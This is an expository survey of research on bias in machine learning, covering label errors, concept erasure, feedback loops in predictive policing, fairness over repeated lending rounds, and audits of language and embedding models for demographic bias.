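Removing information can also cause bias. *Aligned but Blind* investigated why alignment made Llama 3 less likely to endorse openly racist statements but more likely to pair "black" with unpleasant words. The researchers copied the model's activations for "black" and "white" from the word-pairing task into a question about whether a word referred to race or colour. The aligned model's activations favoured "colour", while the base model's favoured neither answer strongly.

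*Aligned but Blind* suggests that the aligned model avoids racial bias only when it represents the input as being about race. When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model did represent race, and the share of biased pairings fell to 38.5%, below the 50% expected by chance. Names also clearly signalled race in the mortgage study, which may explain why Gemma retained racial information there.

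To test the explanation, the researchers replaced the activations for "black" and "white" with ones from a prompt that was clearly about race. This reduced biased pairings in the 8-billion-parameter model from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated the words as racial reduced them to 42.4%. Those examples also described racial disparities, so they may have taught the model to avoid bias in other ways. Replacing the activations didn't involve these examples, and its effect supports the idea that making race more explicit inside a model can reduce bias.

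### Correcting one attribute can affect others

Fairness training can also change how a model treats groups the developer did not target. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das trained three models on pairs of better and worse answers to questions about gender. The questions came from BBQ, the benchmark that Taraghi and colleagues used, where the correct answer is "unknown" unless the question gives enough context.

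Overall accuracy improved for every attribute in all three models. But on questions about physical appearance without enough context, it fell in all three:

| Model | Without context: before | Without context: after | With context: before | With context: after | Overall: before | Overall: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% | 77.8% | 47.3% | 72.5% | 68.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% | 43.3% | 68.0% | 88.2% | 62.8% | 65.7% |
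| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1% | 85.7% | 66.9% | 75.6% | 77.5% | 80.7% |

Llama also became significantly less accurate on questions about sexual orientation and disability when the questions came without context. The effects on other attributes were often beneficial. For example, all three models became more accurate on questions about race without context.

Half of the training questions had a definite answer, which may have caused the declines by making the models more willing to choose a person when they should have answered "unknown". Paraschou and colleagues measured accuracy, not which person the models chose, so the declines don't necessarily mean more stereotyping. The declines don't show in the overall scores because the gains on questions with context were larger.

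### Why recognisable groups suffer more from wrong labels

Information about groups is especially harmful when the labels for one group are wrong. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, explain this using subgroup separability, which is how easily a model can identify someone's group from the input. A model's prediction for a person with input x combines the patterns in each group's records:

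P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, a) · P(a | x)

Here y is the recorded label, a is a possible group, and P(a | x) is the probability that the person belongs to that group.

Suppose 80% of patients with a certain kind of scan have a disease, in both group A and group B, but doctors missed a quarter of the cases in group B, so only 60% of its patients are recorded as having it. If the scans reveal which group a patient belongs to, the model will predict an 80% risk for group A and 60% for group B. If they don't, and group B makes up a fifth of these patients, the model will predict 76% for everyone, because group A's correct labels largely offset the errors in group B's.

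Jones and Glocker tested this on 11 combinations of medical image dataset and patient attribute. They first measured how well a classifier could identify the groups, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.642 for sex in eye photographs to 0.986 for sex in chest X-rays. For each combination, they then relabelled a random 25% of one group's disease cases as healthy, trained models on the altered data and tested them against correct labels.

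Accuracy fell significantly only where the separability score was above 0.9. As separability increased, the mislabelled group generally lost more accuracy, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

The same reasoning should apply to postcodes, although the experiments covered only medical images. In a segregated city, a postcode may identify race almost as well as an X-ray identifies sex. A crime prediction model could then learn a separate pattern for each racial group even if the developer had removed race from its inputs. Several weak proxies, such as job history and previous arrests, could together have the same effect. A developer can check for such proxies by training a classifier to predict race from all the remaining inputs.

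This would help explain why Ceccon and colleagues found that wrong labels did much more harm when combined with strong proxies. Police patrol by area, so the errors in arrest records may also follow the postcode itself. A model could then learn those errors even where race and postcode were unrelated.

### Erasing the information

Concept erasure tries to remove group information from a model's activations. One method trains a probe, removes the directions it relies on, then repeats the process with a new probe. Another finds the directions that vary most closely with the protected attribute. If the columns of U are these directions, each at right angles to the others and of length 1, erasure replaces the activations h with:

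h − UUᵀh

This can defeat a simple probe, but a more complex one may still find remaining patterns. Race may also be hard to locate in the first place. Tripathy and Buckmann searched for it in Gemma with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into thousands of simpler features, and found no feature that clearly represented race.

Erasure also usually requires data on each person's group, which many organisations do not have. Shao and colleagues instead used people's descriptions of themselves on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, a kind of information that police records rarely contain. They predicted whether an answer would be helpful and measured gaps by attributes such as gender, country and reputation. Erasing information related to the self-descriptions sometimes reduced the gaps more than using the attributes directly, though it could make the predictions less accurate.

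Jones and Glocker prove that when new data have the same distribution as the training data, even perfect erasure cannot both remove group information that an ordinary model would use and keep everything useful for prediction. A developer who tests erasure on more of the same arrest records should therefore expect it to reduce accuracy on those records, even if it makes the model more accurate about actual offending. In Jones and Glocker's image experiments, where the test data were unbiased, removing group information helped the disadvantaged group when separability was high but made predictions worse for both groups when it was low.

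If the activations contain no information about group membership, a model that relies on them will flag equal shares of each group. Erasure therefore has the same weakness as demographic parity when the groups' true rates differ.

Erasure can also damage other knowledge. *GKnow* (2026) found that the neurons responsible for gender stereotypes also carried factual information about gender, so removing them was an unreliable way to debias a model. Some bias benchmarks did not detect the loss of factual knowledge. The results of *Aligned but Blind* also suggest that a model that cannot represent race may fail to detect racial stereotypes in its own output.

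### Is unused information harmless?

One can object that group information doesn't matter unless something uses it. Any model that reads a mortgage application processes the applicant's name, yet Gemma's decisions in the mortgage study were nearly identical for both groups. Models also need some of this information for legitimate purposes, such as choosing the right pronoun.

Earlier studies found only weak or inconsistent links between the bias in a model's activations and the bias in its outputs. Bouchouchi and colleagues found a strong link for professions and sports, and suggest that the earlier studies missed it because they measured activations and outputs with different prompts. The link also varies by model. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) found a moderate correlation of 0.55 in the chat version of Llama 2 and a weaker match in BERT.

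The objection is reasonable for a model that will never change and that a developer has tested on the exact task it will perform. It is much less convincing when the task can change, as the bedtime stories showed. Some systems also use a model's internal representations instead of its answers. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) found that models internally represented florists, nurses and preschool teachers as female, but that some or most of the models labelled these workers male when forced to choose. A system that uses the representations could therefore show a different bias from the one in the model's answers.

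Later fine-tuning is the greater concern for crime prediction, because a model can fit arrest records better by using group information it didn't use before. Erasing that information beforehand may not help much, because the model can relearn it from postcodes and other proxies in the records. SentDebias, a form of concept erasure, made little difference in Steed and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

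## How predictions shape the next training data

In the examples so far, someone collected the training data before using the model. When a police force keeps retraining its model, the model also learns from data it helped to create. Officers patrol where the model predicts crime and record some of the crime that is there, while similar offences elsewhere go unseen. When the force retrains the model on the new records, the heavily patrolled places look more dangerous than before. In this feedback loop, the model's earlier predictions censor its later training data. Lum and Isaac's Oakland simulation produced such a loop, but it did not establish how far the loop would go or what might stop it.

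### An urn model of patrols

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the loop to a simple mathematical model. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn holds one ball for every recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, he or she adds another ball of that colour to the urn. The chance of finding a crime equals the neighbourhood's true crime rate, so the officer has no prejudice. Patrols do not change how much crime occurs.

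Suppose the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones, although the officer would find a crime on half of all visits to either neighbourhood. The first four days might go like this:

| Day | Chance of patrolling A | Patrol | Crime found | Records afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | A | Yes | A 7, B 4 |
| 2 | 64% | A | No | A 7, B 4 |
| 3 | 64% | A | Yes | A 8, B 4 |
| 4 | 67% | B | Yes | A 8, B 5 |

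Averaged over many such urns, A's share of the records stays at 60%, because A gets 60% of the visits and so 60% of the new finds. On average, the loop neither worsens nor corrects the original error. In any single urn, however, luck accumulates, and A's share eventually settles at a random value. This value follows a beta distribution with the starting numbers of balls as its two parameters. If A starts with six of the ten balls, there is about a one in six chance that it ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols, and about a one in four chance that it ends up with less than half.

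A longer history makes the error more stable. If the urn starts with 600 red balls and 400 black ones, A's final share will usually be within three percentage points of 60%, although the correct share is 50%. A rule that always sent the officer to the neighbourhood with more records would be worse, because the officer would never visit B.

The outcome is more extreme when the true crime rates differ, even slightly. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If the urn holds n(A) red balls and n(B) black ones, the chance that the next recorded crime comes from B is:

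11 · n(B) / (10 · n(A) + 11 · n(B))

With 50 balls of each colour, B's expected share of new records is 52.4%, more than its current share of 50%. B's expected share of new records is always larger than its share of old ones, so its share tends to keep rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually receives all the patrols. Their ideal is to divide police between neighbourhoods in proportion to crime, which would give B only 52.4%.

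This process can be very slow. If we ignore chance, B's share in this example takes about 67,000 visits to rise from 50% to 60%. The process is faster when crime rates differ more or when the model forgets old records, since new finds then make up more of the data. In a simulation based on the Oakland drug data, Ensign and colleagues gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing after each round. They compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents, which had estimated drug use of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. The first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 days.

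### Reports from residents and a correction

Residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby, so their reports weaken the loop. Let w be the weight that the model gives to reports and 1 − w the weight it gives to officers' finds. B's share of patrols, x, then settles where it equals B's share of new records:

x = b / (a + b)

a = λ(A) · [w + (1 − w)(1 − x)]

b = λ(B) · [w + (1 − w)x]

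Here λ is the true crime rate in each neighbourhood. If reports and finds have equal weight and the crime rates are 10% and 11%, B receives 53.6% of patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. If the rates are 10% and 30%, it receives 82% when it should receive 75%. Reports therefore prevent runaway feedback but leave some of the error. The calculation assumes that residents of both neighbourhoods report crime at the true rate, but the Bogotá survey found large differences in reporting between districts.

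Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards a larger share of the crimes found in heavily patrolled places. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball is the other colour. Suppose 90 of 100 patrols go to A and 10 go to B, and half the patrols in each neighbourhood find a crime. The officers find 45 crimes in A and five in B. The rule discards 90% of the finds in A and 10% of those in B, which leaves about 4.5 from each. The records now reflect the neighbourhoods' equal crime rates, despite the unequal patrols. The rule keeps all residents' reports, because they do not depend on where the officer went.

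The same filter works on existing software without changing the program. Ensign and colleagues simulated a year of patrols 300 times with PredPol's algorithm, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of data. Without the filter, the predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct split. With it, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct split.

Discarding finds has the same effect on average as giving them less weight, so the correction resembles Kallus and Zhou's reweighting and shares its weaknesses. If almost no patrols go to B, there are almost no finds from B to keep. The correction also assumes that an officer who visits a neighbourhood finds crime at the true rate. If officers stop more people in A than in B for the same behaviour, the filtered records will still exaggerate crime in A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution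 might not work in that case. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, describes another algorithm that avoids runaway feedback without requiring the true crime rates, but it too relies on simplifying assumptions.

### A simulation in Baltimore

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* used Baltimore's crime records to examine the feedback loop in a city with many neighbourhoods and seasonal changes in crime. It compared PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot-spot policing, in which police concentrate on places with many recent crimes. The study represented hot-spot policing with two versions of a standard smoothed crime map, one using the past month of records and the other using at least a year.

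The simulation began on 1 January 2019 and ran for 300 days. Each day, every officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, so two officers had a 75% chance. The simulation added the detected crimes to the records used to place officers the next day. The researchers ran it 20 times in each of eight settings, covering every combination of 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and records with or without residents' reports.

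They measured accuracy as the share of crimes that officers detected, and fairness in two ways. For race, they compared neighbourhoods where Black residents were the largest group with those where white residents were, taking the gap in the average share of police and the gap in the ratio of police share to crime share. For neighbourhoods, they used the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, to calculate how unevenly police numbers and police-to-crime ratios were spread across the city.

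PredPol did best on average. It was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in five or six, depending on the measure. It also spread police most evenly across neighbourhoods in six settings. The one-month map spread police least evenly in all eight, and the one-year map usually had the largest racial gap.

The ranking changed over time. On the first day PredPol was the most accurate method in four settings, but on the last day the one-year map was the most accurate in six. PredPol's fairness also deteriorated in more settings than that of either map:

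| Settings, out of eight, in which the measure worsened | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police-to-crime ratio | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in police share | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes the data included. Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol's algorithm used data on aggravated assaults alone, but when it used data on all crimes, they shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most settings. Some racial gaps narrowed only because patrols were moving away from the group that initially had more of them. If the shift had continued, the gap would have reopened in the other direction.

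The simulation does not isolate the effect of feedback. None of the eight settings let the models learn from every crime, so some of the drift may reflect real changes in where crime occurred during those 300 days. The simulated patrols also had no effect on crime. The results are more useful as evidence that the methods can drift at different speeds than as a forecast for Baltimore.

### Is prediction worse than what it replaces?

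Police sent officers to places with many past arrests long before they had software to do it. Defenders of predictive policing can therefore argue that it should be compared with the patrols it replaces, which may have the same feedback loop. The Baltimore results partly support this argument, since PredPol was usually fairer than ordinary hot-spot maps over the 300 days. The Los Angeles trial described at the start also partly supports it, since the algorithm did no worse than the analysts.

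Neither study settles what happens over several years. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* notes that the Los Angeles analysis did not examine where police became concentrated after long use. The trial's design would also have hidden much of any feedback loop, because it switched between the algorithm and the analysts from day to day, so crimes found under one method could enter the records used by the other. In Baltimore, the faster deterioration under PredPol suggests that its advantage might not last. The simulated maps are also a poor substitute for human analysts, who may know things missing from the records and may have their own prejudices.

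The argument is therefore reasonable for the first few months of use but largely untested beyond that.

### Language models trained on their own text

Language models can enter a more direct loop, because they can write their own training data. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 biographies written by people and divided equally among 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, which the researchers used for training, and they repeated this process for five rounds. They prompted the model with either the opening words of a real biography to continue or three real biographies as examples. At the start of each round, they either kept training the same model or went back to an earlier one.

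After each round, the model had to choose between a person's real profession and a similar one. For each profession, the researchers calculated the difference between its accuracy for men and for women. The table combines the 28 differences into one figure, their root mean square, in percentage points:

| Training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
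| Same model, real openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Same model, real examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Earlier model, real openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Earlier model, real examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Human text only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |

The gap widened in the first round in all four synthetic versions, then changed irregularly. In the first version, existing differences in some professions grew much larger. The model began 8.8 points less accurate for male nurses than for female nurses and ended 42.8 points less accurate. Its accuracy gap against female attorneys grew from 20.5 to 49.0 points.

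In the second version, the gap rose to 18.8 and then fell almost back to its starting value, probably because the model was getting worse overall rather than becoming fairer. Its accuracy at identifying professions had dropped from 80% to 72%, and its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge had fallen from 42% to 25%, about what random guessing would score.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that a model becomes less fair before its general abilities seriously decline. The first round supports this, since the gap widened while the knowledge score hardly changed. The later rounds are less clear, because in the first version the gap jumped to 20.4 only after the knowledge score had fallen to 36%. The study also covers one small model and one kind of text, and gives no margins of error. Still, the gap stayed between 11 and 13 points when the researchers kept training on human text,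 so the synthetic text probably caused most of the increase.

### Why meeting the constraint every round may not be enough

None of these loops included a fairness constraint. Imposing one each time the model is retrained would limit only the gap between groups in that round's predictions. It would not control how decisions based on those predictions change people, or the records about them, before the next round. For example, Lum and Shah's perfect predictor of rearrest would pass an equalised odds check in every round, however lopsided the records became.

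Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied how decisions change people in the case of lending. A borrower who repays gains credit score, and one who defaults loses it. In their simulations, repayment raises the score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150. If ρ is the chance of repayment, the expected change from a loan is:

75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

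A loan therefore raises a person's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. Suppose the disadvantaged group has 100 members. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 50% chance. A bank that lends to the safest applicants first would change the group's average score as follows:

| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in score |
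|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 |
| 50% | +12.8 |
| 70% | +5.3 |
| 90% | −2.3 |

If the bank would otherwise lend to 20% of this group, a demographic parity constraint that raised the figure to 50% would help the group. Raising it to 70% would leave the group worse off than it would be with no constraint, and raising it to 90% would lower its average score. The bank would satisfy demographic parity exactly in all three cases. If it then applied the same rule to the new scores, it could satisfy the constraint again while the group fell further behind.

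Equal opportunity can also do harm by leading the bank to make too many loans. In some populations, it instead leads the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without a constraint. Liu and colleagues prove that either rule can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the distribution of scores and the bank's profits and losses.

Liu and colleagues also simulated lending with American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned from a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity and unconstrained lending did not. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent more cautiously and neither constraint lowered the average. These results cover a single round of lending. They note that the model could be repeated over many rounds, but that wider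 economic changes might then matter more than the bank's decisions.

Biased records can make a fairness constraint more useful. If the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, it will lend too little to that group, so the constraint has more room to increase lending before it does harm.

*Dynamic fairness* (2019) is more favourable to demographic parity than Liu and colleagues are. In its model, every favourable decision improves a group's future success, which leads to more favourable decisions. A group that starts behind can end up receiving none, even from a perfectly accurate classifier that satisfies every common fairness rule except demographic parity. Imposing demographic parity breaks this loop and eventually makes the groups equal. The two papers disagree mostly because *Dynamic fairness* assumes that a loan always helps the borrower, so more lending is always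 better for the group, while Liu and colleagues assume that a default can leave the borrower worse off, so lending beyond some point does harm.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, identify conditions under which greater fairness also benefits the lender. On average, the lender neither gains nor loses money by accepting an applicant at its break-even point. If repaying the loan makes that person a better customer next time, lending slightly more to the disadvantaged group can lower the lender's future losses. The result is simplest for a fairness rule that aims to help the worse-off group and never reduces lending to either group. Under a rule that equalises the groups, the lender may reject more applicants from the advantaged group, so it benefits only if the gain from one group outweighs the loss from the other.

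A lender that counts only its prediction errors can benefit even when borrowers are worse off. If they default, their scores fall, which makes them easier to reject correctly next time. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) describes a similar problem with services such as speech recognition. People whose speech the system often misrecognizes are more likely to stop using it, so their group shrinks in the data. Overall accuracy can then rise even as accuracy for the group's remaining members falls.

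## Which evaluations reveal the remaining bias

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, a random part of the records that they set aside before training. This test can reveal overfitting, but not errors that run through all the records, because the same police force, lender or hospital produced both the training and test data.

Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries a month, and the police record 30 in one and 60 in the other. A model that predicts 30 and 60 will match the held-out records perfectly, while a model that correctly predicts 100 in each will look badly wrong. Testing on more of the same records only measures more precisely how well a model predicts recorded burglaries, not actual ones.

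Fairness checks have the same weakness, as the earlier equalised odds example showed. Ceccon and colleagues warn that this makes label bias especially likely to go undetected. To detect it, a test needs something the records lack, such as a set of correct labels or an assumption about how many labels are wrong.

### Adding known errors to clean data

Researchers can corrupt some trusted labels in the training data and test the model on the original labels, as Ceccon and colleagues did in the experiments described earlier. They changed 0, 20, 80 or 100% of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. In a separate experiment, they removed the disadvantaged group from the training data.

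The table shows how often the model predicted the favourable outcome for members of the disadvantaged group who had that outcome in the unaltered test data. For the medical images, the favourable outcome is a diagnosis, because it leads to treatment.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Labels unchanged | 20% changed | 80% changed | 100% changed | Group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income: women | 53% | 40% | 7% | 5% | 41% |
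| Income: unmarried people | 29% | 22% | 3% | 2% | 37% |
| COMPAS: Black defendants | 68% | 55% | 11% | 7% | 72% |
| Local crime rates: non-white communities | 57% | 50% | 25% | 18% | 63% |
| Employment: non-white people | 79% | 77% | 69% | 66% | 78% |
| German credit: people aged 25 or under | 82% | 78% | 60% | 54% | 85% |
| Chest X-rays: women | 44% | 40% | 18% | 3% | 39% |
| Skin conditions: people with dark skin | 61% | 53% | 48% | 42% | 58% |

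Changing 20% of the labels lowered the figure in all eight rows, while removing the group raised it in four and lowered it in four.

Ceccon and colleagues suggest that, when some labels are wrong, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training may be better than including it. With 20% of the labels changed, leaving the group out gave a smaller equal opportunity gap in six of the eight comparisons, but the difference was larger than the variation between training runs in only one, the comparison by marital status.

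The same experiments show why a test should report each group's results and not only the gap between them. With unaltered labels, a support vector classifier correctly predicted no rearrest for 85% of the white defendants and 68% of the Black defendants whom police did not rearrest. When the researchers changed all of the Black defendants' favourable labels, both figures fell to zero because the model predicted rearrest for everyone. The equal opportunity gap also fell to zero, which is a perfect fairness score on that measure.

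*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* gives a medical example in which demographic parity helps nobody. A cancer treatment benefits patients, on average, only if they have at least a 50% chance of avoiding serious side effects. The hospital already treats everyone above that level, and fewer members of the minority group reach it. To satisfy demographic parity, the hospital would have to treat minority patients whom it expects to harm, or refuse majority patients whom it expects to help.

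Injecting errors into data shows how a model responds to them, but not whether real records contain the same kind of error. Ceccon and colleagues treated the original labels as correct, although the COMPAS labels record rearrests and may already be biased. They also chose at random which favourable labels to change, whereas policing errors tend to cluster by place. In a simulation, the true outcomes are known because the researcher creates them along with the errors, but the results depend on how closely the invented population resembles a real one.

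Their models had no fairness constraint, but the same method can test models that have one. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* trained models to outline faces in photographs after shrinking the outlines in half of the women's training labels. Without a fairness penalty, accuracy measured against the correct outlines differed by 5.5 percentage points between men and women. With penalties for demographic parity, equalised odds or both, the gap was 5.6 to 5.8 points. On photographs of skin lesions, the penalties narrowed the gap between lighter and darker skin from 19.6 to about 13.5 points but reduced overall accuracy by about two points. A constraint can reduce some of the harm from biased labels in one dataset but none in another.

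### Searching for wrong labels without correct ones

Some audits look for signs of label bias in the records themselves. In the image segmentation study, the researchers trained models on part of the data, used them to predict the rest, and counted the places where a model's confident prediction differed from the label. The estimated error rate for women was 3.1% when the researchers corrupted none of the women's outlines, 9.3% when they corrupted a quarter, and 15.0% when they corrupted half. For men, whose outlines they didn't change, it stayed at about 3%. The audit also correctly indicated that the women's outlines were too small.

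The signal weakened when every outline for women was wrong, because the models had learned the errors and their predictions no longer differed from the labels. The audit can also count difficult cases as wrong labels. On the skin lesion images, the estimated error rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the researchers added any errors.

Ceccon and colleagues proposed a related measure, which compares how well a model separates favourable from unfavourable cases in each group. The measure rose as they added label errors to most datasets but barely changed on COMPAS. These audits are therefore least reliable on the crime records that most need auditing. If police consistently miss the same offences in the same places, a model will learn that pattern and its predictions will match the labels.

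### How much error would overturn a finding?

Developers rarely have correct labels for crime, but they can use sensitivity analysis to find how many labels would have to be wrong for a conclusion about fairness to change. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) applied it to people who reoffend without being arrested, whom they call hidden recidivists.

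Let N be the number of people in a group whom police did not rearrest, W the number of those whom the model flagged, and H the number who were in fact hidden recidivists. If police arrested no innocent people and H is no larger than W, the true share of innocent people flagged lies between:

(W − H) / (N − H) and W / (N − H)

Suppose police did not rearrest 600 people, and the model flagged 150 of them, or 25%. If 100 of the 600 reoffended without being rearrested, the model's true false positive rate, meaning the share of people who did not reoffend that it flagged, could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. The rate is 10% if the model flagged all 100 of the hidden reoffenders, and 30% if it flagged none of them. If the true rate in another group is 28%, the data can't show in which group the model flags people who did not reoffend more often.

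Fogliato and colleagues used this method to re-examine COMPAS. For simplicity, they assumed that police had caught every Black reoffender but missed some white ones. If the missed reoffenders made up 12% of white defendants, the two groups would have reoffended at the same rate. Even then, the racial gaps in error rates grew under most of the possibilities.

The reason is that COMPAS already wrongly flagged a smaller share of white defendants and missed a larger share of white reoffenders, and counting the hidden recidivists would widen at least one of these gaps. If COMPAS had flagged most of them, even fewer of its flags on white defendants would have been wrong. If it had flagged few of them, it would have missed an even larger share of white reoffenders.

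The developer's defence of COMPAS, that a score meant the same thing for both groups, was even more fragile. If 4% of white defendants were hidden recidivists, the claim might no longer hold for reoffending, and at 7% it would fail however they were spread across the scores. In another version of the test, 20 hidden recidivists were enough to make the claim fail if they all had a score of 8 out of 10.

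Label errors can also make a fair model look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk model from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. But the discrepancy could disappear if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended without being arrested, which is only 6.9% of white reoffenders. A developer who lowered white offenders' scores to match the arrest data would widen the racial gap in scores and might be correcting an error that did not exist.

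These figures are for the most damaging arrangements of hidden recidivists. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that actual hidden recidivists are probably scattered across the range of scores, so their limits are likely to be too pessimistic. In the police data on robbery and assault described earlier, Black offenders were less likely to be arrested than white ones, so an analysis of those crimes should also consider hidden recidivists among Black defendants.

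*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to models trained under fairness constraints. A developer specifies how much error the data might contain, and a program searches for the greatest unfairness consistent with the data and that amount of error. The program can account for wrong labels, people missing from the data and the organisation's own influence on outcomes. For example, a bank that charges one group higher interest makes default more likely in that group, so its repayment records partly reflect its own pricing.

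All 14 datasets they examined had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. The worst case grew worse quickly when problems combined. For a model trained to satisfy equalised odds on income data, the possible violation reached its maximum when up to 5% of labels could be wrong and up to 5% of the population could be missing. Small subgroups are especially vulnerable. In Ceccon and colleagues' version of the income data, women with high incomes are less than 4% of the people, so errors in 5% of the labels could affect all of them.

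Demographic parity was the most robust rule in these tests because it ignores the labels, but it may still be the wrong rule where the groups' true rates differ. Predictive parity, which requires flags to be correct equally often in each group, was the most fragile.

The limits become much narrower if the developer assumes that errors are random among people in the same group with the same true outcome. The offenders whom police caught are then representative of all offenders, so the developer can calculate exactly what share of offenders the model misses. But policing errors are often not random, and the narrow limits would then be misleading. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with few assumptions and adding others one at a time to see which are responsible for the result.

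Choosing a plausible amount of error is harder than doing the calculation. Victim surveys show that the police never hear of about half of violent victimisations, which makes an error of 5% look small. But a conclusion about fairness depends mostly on how the unreported share differs between groups, which surveys measure less well.

### Changing only the group

Paired tests check whether a model responds to group membership itself. A researcher writes two versions of the same case, changes only the group, and compares the outputs, as in the mortgage study that used Black and white names. The test needs no outcome labels, so wrong labels can't distort it.

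*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models this way, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer versions have since replaced. The models read transcripts of invented emergency calls and assigned each a priority from 1 (no police response needed) to 5 (an immediate response by specialists). The test used 15 pairs of transcripts, five each for religion, gender and race, in both English and Mandarin. Each model rated every transcript 30 times in each language, with different opening and closing phrases, for a total of 19,800 outputs.

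Six of the pairs described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage situation. Changing the group shifted the priority of these calls by an average of only 0.015 levels. The other nine pairs were ambiguous, such as a man loitering or a bag left at a station, and their average shift was 0.207 levels. All 34 shifts of half a level or more came from ambiguous calls. An audit that used only obvious emergencies would have missed nearly all the bias.

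The direction of the shift varied even for the same group. The table gives the average change in priority across the 11 models:

| Call | Change to the transcript | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man leaves a bag at a subway station | Adds Muslim dress or name | +0.39 | +0.23 |
| Man loiters near a monument | Adds Muslim dress or name | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| Aggressive man outside a bar | Describes him as Black | +0.12 | +0.06 |
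| Caller followed home by a man | Describes him as Black | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| Caller followed home | Caller is a woman instead of a man | +0.27 | +0.37 |

The Mandarin results for race were not statistically significant. Guey and colleagues averaged the absolute sizes of the shifts across these calls so that positive and negative shifts would not cancel. By that measure, the models responded most to religion (0.193) and least to race (0.082). The average for gender was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, and the average for race was about half as large. Individual models ranged from 0.033 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.269 for DeepSeek V3.2.

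Some of these shifts contradict the idea that models simply exaggerate stereotypes. They may be a side effect of training meant to prevent racist answers, but the audit can't establish the cause. It also can't show which priority was correct. If a model gives the loitering call a lower priority when the man appears to be Muslim, the priority may be too low in that version or too high in the other.

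For religion and race, the comparison transcript didn't describe the person's group, so some of the effect may come from adding any description. A version that describes a white man would help separate this from the effect of the particular group. The study also had only five scenarios for each attribute. Repeating them with different greetings makes the averages for those calls more precise but reveals little about other calls.

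*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Embedding Models* (Dutta, 2026) applies a paired test to software that searches crime reports. An embedding model converts each report and query into a list of numbers, and the software ranks reports by how similar their numbers are to the query's. The test used 50 short reports written by language models, each in five versions, in which the suspect or witness was white, Black, Asian, Hispanic or of no stated race. Six embedding models compared these versions with queries such as "Who assaulted someone?"

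For violent and property crime, reports that mentioned a Black, Asian or Hispanic person matched the queries slightly less well than reports that mentioned no race. Reports that mentioned a white person showed no significant difference. The statistically significant differences were at most 0.068 standard deviations, and researchers usually regard anything below 0.2 as negligible.

Dutta argues that even small differences could matter if investigators read only the first few results. Adding a race moved a report 1.8 to 7.4 places on average, depending on the model. If this pushed reports about non-white suspects down the list, investigators would see more white suspects than they should.

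The rankings are weak evidence of such an effect. Each list for violent or property crime contained five nearly identical versions of 20 incidents, 100 reports in all, so a report could move several places just by switching order with other versions of the same incident. The average also counts moves up and down equally. The model with the smallest differences in similarity had the largest changes in rank, probably because its scores were so close together. A police department's choice of model could therefore depend on which measure it used.

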